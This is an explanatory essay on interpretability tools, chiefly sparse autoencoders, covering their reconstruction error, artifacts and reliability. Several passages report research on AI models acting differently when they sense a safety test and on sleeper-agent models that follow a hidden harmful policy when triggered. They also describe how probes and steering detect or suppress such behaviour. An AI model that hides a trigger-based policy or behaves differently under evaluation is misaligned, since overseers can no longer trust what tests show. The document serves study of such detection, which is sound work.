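# Should interpretability research wait for better tools before drawing conclusions?

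## What interpretability tools do and what the objection says

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network and intervene on them. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training procedure but not what the model learns from it, so they can have access to every number in a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Researchers hope that understanding a model's internals would let them predict its behaviour in untested situations, or detect deception that its outputs do not reveal.

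Interpretability tools are imperfect. Sparse autoencoders are the most popular tool for searching a model without specifying in advance what to look for. They reconstruct the model's internal state only approximately, and some of the structure they show comes from the tool rather than the model. The objection is that, because of these defects, such tools cannot yet support conclusions about how models work, and the field should build better ones first.

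### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that appears in many studies, the list has 2,304 entries, so an activation is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Each layer reads the incoming activations and adds to them, and after the last layer the model turns the result into a probability for every possible next token.

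Early researchers tried to interpret single neurons, the individual units of a layer. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers then turned to directions in activation space, each a fixed mixture of many entries. On this view, a model represents a property such as "this text is French" by shifting the activation along one direction, and the stronger the property, the larger the shift. A feature is a concept or property that the model itself represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets two conditions for a feature. Its strength must predict the presence of the concept, and changing it must change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. The survey treats the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts,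 while others seem to occupy curved surfaces or depend on several directions at once.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This can work if only a few features are active at once, because small overlaps among a few directions cause little confusion. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron would help represent many features. But it remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

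### Sparse dictionaries

If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set, and researchers could try to recover that set from a big sample of activations. A sparse dictionary is a set of directions learned for this purpose. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately on the activations of the model they want to study.

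Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which assumes that a given latent matches something the model represents, and this is the point in dispute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, uses "latent" because "feature" already has too many meanings.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength z for every latent, setting negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction d and adds up the results:

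x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, m is the number of latents and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the latents, weighted by λ. A penalty on the number of active latents would express sparsity more directly, but that number changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also usually fix every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the SAE any sparser. Newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents.

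In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and aimed for between 80 and 320 active latents per token. They measured fidelity by explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation.

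Three dimensions are few enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a dictionary has four latents, each with a direction of length one:

- "French": (1, 0, 0)
- "law": (0, 1, 0)
- "number": (0, 0, 1)
- "French law": (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The fourth direction overlaps with the first two, as some direction must when there are four of them in three dimensions. (In a real dictionary most overlaps are far smaller.) On a token from a French statute the model computes the activation x = (3, 4, 0.4). Let λ be 1 and the offset b be zero. Some of the ways to rebuild x are these:

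| Active latents and strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" 3, "law" 4 | (3, 4, 0) | 0.16 | 7 | 7.16 |
| "French law" 5 | (3, 4, 0) | 0.16 | 5 | 5.16 |
| "French law" 5, "number" 0.4 | (3, 4, 0.4) | 0 | 5.4 | 5.40 |
| "French law" 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6, 0) | 0.41 | 4.5 | 4.91 |

No combination of the four latents has a lower total than the last row. An encoder can produce this row. With weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an offset of −0.5, it gives the "French law" latent a value of 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5, and suitable weights keep the other three at zero.

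The reconstruction error is x − x̂ = (0.3, 0.4, 0.4). Some of it is the weak "number" component, which was left out because including it would have increased the penalty more than it reduced the error. The rest arises because the penalty lowers the strong latent's strength from 5 to 4.5.

The first two rows matter more for the objection. They rebuild the activation equally well, and the single latent is preferred only because 5 is less than 7. That latent is a discovery if the model has a feature for French law, but an artifact, a pattern produced by the penalty, if the model keeps "French" and "law" apart and later layers read them separately. The formula gives the same result either way because it contains nothing about later layers. It also contains no labels, which a person or another language model writes afterwards by looking at the texts on which a latent is most active.

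A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation. Researchers can replace some of a model's layers with transcoders to get a replacement model, then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the latents influence one another and the output on one prompt.

### Probes, steering and patching

Sparse dictionaries are meant for exploring a model when nobody knows in advance what it represents. A second family of tools starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind.

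A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. For example, they can test whether a layer carries information about grammar by collecting its activations for tokens marked as nouns or verbs and fitting a weighted sum of the entries that separates the two. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the layer carries that information, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

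A difference-in-means direction is even simpler to compute. It is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. Barez and colleagues describe how Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used one on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a hidden, harmful policy when it gave 2024. The contrasting prompts were short dialogues in which the assistant answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Yet the activation's component along the resulting direction was higher for a triggered input than for an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

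Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see how the output changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. They found a direction tied to the model's awareness of being tested and used it to suppress that awareness, so they could observe how the model behaved without it.

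Ablation instead removes a direction w from an activation h by subtracting the part of h that lies along w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. In the example above, ablating "French" from (3, 4, 0.4) leaves (0, 4, 0.4). This also reduces the component along "French law" from 5 to 3.2, so ablating one direction can change the components along others that overlap with it.

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". If copying the activation for "France" at some layer into the second run changes the answer to "Paris", that activation carries information about the country, and the model uses it. This inference is less reliable when researchers patch only a chosen part of the activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that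 such a patch can change the output as intended and still mislead researchers about which part of the activation the model normally uses.

None of these methods reconstructs a whole activation, so none leaves a reconstruction error. This is partly because they do less. For example, a probe for grammar cannot find a feature that nobody thought to look for.

### The objection in five premises

The case for waiting can be set out as follows.

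1. Current sparse dictionaries leave much of what happens in a model unexplained.
2. Part of the structure they do show is artifact: it comes from the tool, its training data or its settings.
3. A tool with these defects cannot support conclusions about a model's internals.
4. Better methods are attainable.
5. Waiting for them is affordable.

People use this objection to argue for two different conclusions. The weaker one is that researchers should withhold mechanistic claims that rest on these tools. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation strictly, as one that traces a behaviour to particular variables inside the model and the causal routes between them, shows how these parts combine, predicts what the model will do with new inputs, and can be tested by intervening on the model. Someone who accepts the weaker conclusion can still use an SAE to look for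 hypotheses or flag suspicious inputs, as long as they do not present its latents as the model's own working parts.

The strong conclusion is that researchers should stop applying the present tools and put their effort into new ones. The first three premises are enough for the weak conclusion, but the strong one needs all five. It also needs an unlisted assumption, that the search for better tools would go at least as well if nobody were using the old ones. This is doubtful, since researchers found some of the known defects by using the tools. For example, Sharkey and colleagues describe the finding that SAEs trained on general text mostly lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have them. It is hard to see how anyone would have learned this without looking for such a latent.

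The objection depends mainly on premise 3, which links the defects described in the first two premises to the verdict. As it stands, premise 3 is too coarse, because "conclusions about a model's internals" covers claims of very different strength. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the claim that information is present in an activation from the claim that the model uses it, and both from an account of what a component does in the computation. The toy dictionary is adequate for the first kind of claim. Its "French law" latent would be a fair sign that the text is about French law, even if the model had no such feature, but it would be poor evidence of which variables the later layers read.

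It is also unclear which tools the objection covers. Premises 1 and 2 are about sparse dictionaries. Probes and patching have their own faults, but an argument from reconstruction error does not apply to them, so a call to stop using "the tools" would need a separate case against each.

### Who argues which premise

None of the critics and defenders discussed below holds all five premises. The full objection combines points that different people have made, often while arguing for a different recommendation.

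Premise 1 has the clearest support. Sharkey and colleagues say that the reconstruction errors of sparse dictionaries are too high. They add that the errors are not purely random, which suggests that the dictionaries miss something systematic. Barez and colleagues warn that a team may examine a fraction of a model's computation, find no circuit for deception, and wrongly conclude that there is none.

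The evidence for premise 2 comes mainly from comparisons with random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some components frozen at random values score almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the result in its title. Both results are primarily about the tests. They show that a latent can score well without being meaningful, but not that the latents are artifacts. Korznikov and colleagues propose their baselines as a check for future SAEs and do not call for an end to SAE training.

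*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the more theoretical argument that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to yield "features of the activations", which help to describe their statistics, rather than the features that the model's own computations use. The choice between "French law" and its two components is a small example of this problem. Someone defending the post in the comments agreed that the argument was not conclusive.

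The support for premise 3 is mostly for a milder version of it. Hu and colleagues argue that every interpretation depends in part on how the researcher took the measurement, and that an object revealed by a method is not automatically a mechanism. They propose a sequence of further experiments on the same models. A forum post, *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, comes closer to the full premise. It describes a thought experiment in which scientists study a microprocessor by disabling its parts one at a time, the counterpart of activation patching, and learn nothing about its real structure. The post concludes that such experiments "aren't very useful" without better concepts. But the problem it describes is a shortage of ideas, which more accurate dictionaries would not fix.

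Premise 4 is popular, and most of its supporters want the work to continue. Sharkey and colleagues think the field may need entirely new ways of decomposing a network, but in the same review they also call for more use of existing methods. The review gathers the views of its many authors, who may not all agree with every one. Lee Sharkey went further in a talk that became the post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, where he says that the current wave of research has entered a crisis and that a third wave may be about to begin. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends complete understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and reports progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits.

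In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) accepts that current approaches may never deliver the insight people want, but expects that researchers can find approaches that do. Potts would like the field to carry on much as it has, and offers a precedent in *Methodological disaster zone*. When researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, faced reports that their breakthroughs came from contaminated data, they made further progress without declaring a crisis.

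Premise 5 is the hardest to find a defender for. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, starts from the opposite concern in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thinks the advance of AI cannot be stopped, but that people can still influence what gets built first, what it is used for and how it reaches the public. If the advance will not pause, there is little time for an open-ended wait. The researchers whom Barez and colleagues call pragmatic, who judge methods by their results on concrete safety tasks, do not recommend waiting either. They would use whatever works on today's models, including methods that do not examine their internals.

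In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that models can be explained from their smallest parts upwards, because such systems are probably too complex. They would rather study a model's representations from the top down. This amounts to rejecting premise 4 for mechanistic methods, which is different from arguing that researchers should wait for better ones.

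## Unexplained error in sparse dictionaries

Premise 1 is that current sparse dictionaries leave much of what happens in a model unexplained. Researchers measure this shortfall mainly by comparing the dictionary's reconstruction of an activation with the original, or by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the original and measuring how much worse it predicts text.

### Explained variance and loss increase

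The comparison with the original activation gives the explained variance, which Korznikov and colleagues used as their measure of fidelity:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over a large sample of tokens. Many papers instead report the remainder, the fraction of variance unexplained.

For the other measure, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with x̂, and let the later layers continue from there, which is called splicing. They then measure the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If splicing raises the loss by 0.1, the geometric mean of p falls by about 10%. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's dictionaries on the Gemma 3 models, uses both measures.

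Some papers convert the loss increase into a percentage, the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with splicing) / (loss with ablation − original loss)

Ablation here means removing the whole activation, which often damages the model so badly that the percentage of loss recovered looks high. Suppose the original loss is 2.5, ablation raises it to 10.5, and splicing in the dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 2.9. The dictionary has recovered 95% of the loss, but the probability of the correct token has fallen by a third.

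Another limitation of all loss figures is that they depend only on the probability given to the token that came next. A spliced model could give that token the same probability as before while changing the probabilities of all the others. Researchers detect such changes with the KL divergence, which measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another.

### How much current dictionaries leave out

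In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested 44 released dictionaries from four collections on Wikipedia text, along with six from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection Alibaba's Qwen team built for its own models. The 44 dictionaries explained between 58% and 95% of the variance. The table shows one large dictionary from a middle or later layer of each of six models. Its last column excludes the single direction along which the activations vary most, for reasons explained below.

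| Collection | Model and layer | Latents | Active per token | Explained variance | Same, without the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 65,536 | 74 | 82% | 78% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B, 21 | 131,072 | 110 | 85% | 77% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 89% | 75% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 68% | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-2, 8 | 131,072 | 32 | 85% | 85% |
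| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-8B, 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 72% | 72% |

The dictionaries differ in size and in how many latents they may use at once, so the rows are not a ranking. The Qwen-Scope row excludes the 0.8% of tokens with extremely large activations, because the Qwen team filtered such activations out of the training data.

To measure the effect on loss, Delisle and Tan used smaller dictionaries that they had trained themselves, with 64 active latents per token. Splicing one into a single middle layer raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 across nine models. The probability of the correct next token therefore fell by roughly 8% to 21%.

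In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's text predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

### Why the two measures disagree

Explained variance weights each direction by the size of the activation along it, which may not match how much later layers depend on that direction. In the French-law example, the activation was (3, 4, 0.4), and a reconstruction of (3, 4, 0) misses less than 1% of its squared length. But the missing part matters a great deal if a later layer uses the third entry to decide whether a digit comes next.

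In real models the imbalance can be extreme. A few tokens, often including the first one in the text, have enormous values in a few entries, which researchers call massive activations. As a result, one direction can carry almost all the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B it carries 99.89%. If w₁ is that direction's share, the unexplained fraction splits into two parts:

total unexplained = w₁ × (unexplained along the direction) + (1 − w₁) × (unexplained elsewhere)

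Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the unexplained variance. The dictionary that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Those directions hold only 0.11% of the total variance, so the dictionary still explained 99.96% of the total. Replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.115. Their dictionary for Gemma-2-2B explained less of the variance, about 95%, but raised the loss by only 0.089.

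They also found a case where the two measures moved in opposite directions. Before training another dictionary on Qwen-2.5-7B, they rescaled the activations to make the variance more even across directions. The total unexplained variance rose to 2.4 times its previous value, while the loss of the spliced model fell from 2.505 to 2.465. The new dictionary was slightly worse at reconstructing the dominant direction and much better at reconstructing everything else.

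The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of dictionary. The Qwen-Scope dictionary in the table explains 72% of the variance, but this rises to 85% when all tokens are included, because of a handful of huge activations. Outside the dominant direction, the same dictionary does far worse on all tokens than guessing the average would.

Other teams have seen milder disagreements between explained variance and loss. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on a small Qwen model with a target of 80 or 160 active latents. The higher target barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that, at similar unexplained variance, dictionaries for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, raise the loss more than dictionaries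 for a single component's output. That makes sense because an error in the residual stream affects everything the earlier layers have contributed.

So a high explained variance can hide a large error in the part of the activation that distinguishes one text from another. Even a high score everywhere would not show that the latents match the model's features.

### What larger dictionaries fix

Adding more latents reduces the unexplained error, but slowly. In Delisle and Tan's measurements at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 latents active, quadrupling the total number of latents reduces the unexplained variance from 24% to 21%.

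Gao and colleagues described this pattern with a formula, which they fitted at one layer of a GPT-4 model:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

L is the reconstruction error, n is the number of latents, and k is the number active at once. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and B(k) remains, so the fit predicts that some error would persist at a given sparsity however many latents were added. Gao and colleagues speculated that this error might be dense structure, such as noise, that cannot be written as a sum of a few directions.

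In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for another explanation in the shape of the activations. They fitted the formula without its floor to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Extra latents helped more in some layers than in others, and geometric measurements of the activations predicted these differences better than layer depth alone. They also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces. Extra latents helped less on surfaces with more independent directions of variation, and more strongly curved surfaces left a larger error at the largest dictionary size tested. A few straight directions can only approximate a curve, so if some of a model's features are curved, as Barez and colleagues think, part of the error may come from the dictionary's use of straight directions. The evidence for a floor in real models is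 weaker, because only a few layers had dictionaries in enough sizes to estimate one.

Curvature could also lead a dictionary to use huge numbers of latents to cover one common curved feature ever more finely, and leave too few for rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers this problem but leaves open whether it happens in practice. In the paper's toy experiments, dictionaries soon stopped benefiting from extra latents when the curved feature also varied in strength, which suggests the problem may not arise.

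### What the error contains

If the error were random noise, researchers could treat it like the error of any imprecise instrument. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They computed the error x − x̂ for about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and fitted a linear function that predicts the error from x. On held-out activations, they could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. The results ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the length, depending on the model, layer and dictionary.

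The French-law example shows how an error can be predictable. If a dictionary always drops the "number" component, its error on every token is the third entry of x, which a linear function can copy. A predictable error therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing whole directions. Gemma Scope reconstructions are also about 10% shorter than the originals, which would make the error predictable too. But if shortening were the only cause, the predicted error would point the same way as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, and Engels and colleagues found a value of around 0.5.

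As the dictionaries grew, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers of both Gemma models, while the predictable part shrank. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well, and found latents that were harder to interpret, than SAEs trained on the predictable part. Engels and colleagues conclude that the unpredictable part probably contains fewer undiscovered features, and that larger dictionaries alone may not remove it. It still affects the model's performance, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

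They also compared dictionaries token by token. A small dictionary's error on a token, multiplied by a single constant, predicted a larger dictionary's error on the same token well. Larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same contexts as smaller ones. Anyone studying a particular prompt should measure the error on that prompt, because the average error is a poor guide to it.

Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The SAEs seemed to make errors to which the model was especially sensitive.

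Later experiments give a less alarming explanation. Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, and then Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations. A random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions mostly points where real activations rarely vary, and changes in that direction have little effect on the model's output. SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other errors of the same size along directions the model uses. They still do harm, and testing a model with random noise underestimates how much.

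### What a percentage means for a particular claim

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, later asked what it means for the error to be lower but still not zero. McDougall and colleagues list a similar question among their open problems, asking how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice. There is probably no general answer, because the same percentage of error can invalidate one claim and be irrelevant to another.

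The Gemma-2-9B dictionary in the table explains 85% of the variance. Suppose the model represents some concept along one direction that carries 0.5% of the variance. If the dictionary loses the concept completely, the unexplained variance rises by only half a percentage point. The unexplained 15% could include thirty such concepts, if their directions were at right angles to one another. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so an average direction carries about 0.03% of the variance, and the lost concept's direction would carry about 18 times as much.

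Rare concepts are even easier to lose. If a property is present on a fraction p of tokens and shifts the activation by a distance s, it contributes p(1 − p)s² to the variance. Even if the shift is so large that s² equals the total variance, a property that appears on one token in 10,000 contributes only about 0.01% of the variance. A dictionary could miss it with almost no effect on its score, so training does little to make the dictionary learn it. Many properties that matter for safety, such as an intention to deceive, might be similarly rare.

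None of this shows that a given concept is missing, and researchers can check if they already know its direction. For a direction w of length one, they can compute the explained variance along w alone:

1 − E[(w·(x − x̂))²] / Var(w·x)

A linear probe or a difference in means could supply w, though not for a concept that nobody has thought of.

Reconstruction error is therefore a serious problem for claims that something is absent from a model, such as the mistaken conclusion, which Barez and colleagues warn about, that a model is not deceptive. It is also a problem for claims of completeness, because an account that traces an answer to ten latents may omit a contribution from the error. Attribution graphs include separate error nodes for this reason. Researchers can test a completeness claim by replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction, leaving out the error. If the behaviour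 persists, the latents are enough to produce it, however large the overall error, although the original model may still produce it in another way.

A causal claim about one direction needs much less. Steering along a latent's direction leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the dictionary could not rebuild. If the output changes as predicted, and suitable control edits do not have the same effect, then the direction influences the output, and that conclusion does not depend on rebuilding the other 15%.

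Delisle and Tan ran an experiment of this type on Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model sentences in which the next word should be "is" or "are", and replaced the strengths of five latents with those from a matching sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. They left the reconstruction error unchanged. The edit switched the model's preferred verb in about 65% of the test sentences, which used different words and templates from those used to choose the latents. Copying the strengths from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not switch the preference, and editing five randomly chosen latents never did. The dictionary left 21% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The experiment still showed that the five latents affect the choice of verb, though the unexplained variance leaves room for other routes to the same choice.

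The same experiment shows that a negative result can be weak evidence. On Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan first searched the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, and editing the best five never switched the verb. They then excluded latents that overlapped with the dominant direction and searched the next 50 in the same dictionary, and the edit worked in 32% of sentences. Someone who stopped after the first search might have concluded that the dictionary contained nothing about singular and plural subjects.

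## Artifacts of sparse dictionaries

Premise 2, that part of the structure these tools show is artifact, is true for sparse dictionaries. Researchers can show in small artificial cases how training produces latents that match no feature, and they find the same patterns in dictionaries for real models. It is much less clear how much of a given dictionary is artifact, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare it with.

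### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often has several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent, which researchers call feature splitting. In one dictionary from Google's Gemma Scope collection, for example, one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, regard this as mostly harmless, since anyone looking for "starts with L" can find both latents and combine them. But if splitting leaves a dictionary with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, the dictionary doesn't show whether the model treats punctuation as a single category.

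Feature absorption is a more serious problem. A general latent seems to track a concept but is inactive on some instances of it, where a more specific latent is active instead. At layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that is active on most tokens that start with "s", but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active.

They then tested whether the "short" latent also carried information about the first letter. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other. They had already used a linear probe to find a direction for "starts with S", and they repeated the test after deleting that component from the latent's direction. Removing the latent now had no significant effect, which showed that it had absorbed the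 first-letter information.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). The token "sun" has the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1) because it also starts with S. The table compares two dictionaries, each with two latents whose directions have length one.

| | Clean dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
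| Direction of latent A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of latent B | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Strengths on "sun" | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | A 1, B 1 | A 0, B 1.41 |
| Penalty on "sun", with λ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty on "short", with λ = 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower penalty, so training favours it for any λ above zero. An encoder can produce these strengths with weights (1, −1) for latent A, which give 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short", and (0, 1.41) for latent B. Absorption also helps dictionaries that keep only the k strongest latents, since it frees one of the k places.

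Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let the encoder weights of latent A be (1, −δ), so that δ = 0 gives the clean dictionary and δ = 1 complete absorption. If p is the share of tokens with both features and q the share with only the general one, the average total strength of the two latents is

p(2 − δ) + q

This expression falls steadily as δ increases. The proof does not fix the decoder directions at length one. Fixing them at that length changes the first term to p(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which also falls as δ increases.

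The proof assumes that the specific feature never appears without the general one, as with "short" and "starts with S". If the specific feature sometimes appears alone, absorption can be partial. In a toy experiment where this happened 5% of the time, the general latent's strength dropped from 1 to 0.67 when both features were present.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of released ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent. A latent for deception could activate on most deceptive text but not on the cases that a more specific latent covers, and reading the texts that activate it most would not reveal the gap. Absorption is less of a problem for a positive claim about one latent. The experiment on "short" established what one latent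 does, even though its dictionary has absorption.

### Hedging and nested dictionaries

Narrower dictionaries may reduce absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different artifact that gets worse as dictionaries get narrower. When two features are correlated and only one has its own latent, training mixes some of the other feature into that latent.

Minimizing reconstruction error can make a latent mix correlated features. In one toy case, a dictionary has a single latent, 30% of activations are (1, 0), 10% are (1, 1) and the rest are zero. If the latent points along (1, 0), it misses the second feature a tenth of the time, and the average squared error is 0.1. If it tilts to (0.96, 0.29), the error falls to 0.07. Training therefore produces the tilted latent, although the two features are separate in the data. When the features tend not to occur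 together, the latent includes a negative component of the second one.

To look for hedging in real models, they added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' directions should shift along the new latents' directions. The shift was larger than random directions would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and by far the largest at 4,096 and below. In one dictionary, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such links.

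A real dictionary almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features, so many latents probably contain small amounts of other features. Anyone who steers with even a well-tested latent therefore also adds a little of the correlated features, and needs control edits to find out which feature changes the output.

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. A general latent in the innermost group cannot easily fail to fire on "short", because the specific latent that would compensate is outside that group.

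Bussmann and colleagues compared the Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, a standard design that keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of activations. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. This rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of tokens whose first letter a probe identifies correctly. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance (70%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption comes from the training objective and is not a fundamental limit of SAEs.

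However, the innermost groups are narrow dictionaries, so hedging affects them more. Chanin and colleagues found that the two artifacts push a general latent in opposite directions, and that giving the inner groups less weight in training can make the two effects roughly cancel. This produced an almost perfect dictionary in a toy model, and on Gemma-2-2B it improved several test scores over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers do not expect this reweighting to remove either artifact completely, because no single weighting suits every feature.

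### Do different dictionaries agree?

If dictionaries recovered a model's own features, two dictionaries trained on the same data should have mostly the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets a dictionary's starting values. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one to one, maximizing average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

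By this standard, two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries with 131,072 latents each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

These figures depend on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents for each activation. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training also increased agreement, while adding latents reduced it.

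Each run may find a different sample from a very large set of real features, or the runs may divide the same activations in different but equally useful ways. Some unmatched latents are easy to interpret, which fits the first explanation. In one run, a latent responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description predicted very well where it would be active. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. But latents that appeared in more runs were easier to interpret on average. Paulo and Belrose prefer to see a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations. Under either explanation, a single dictionary is not a complete list of a model's features.

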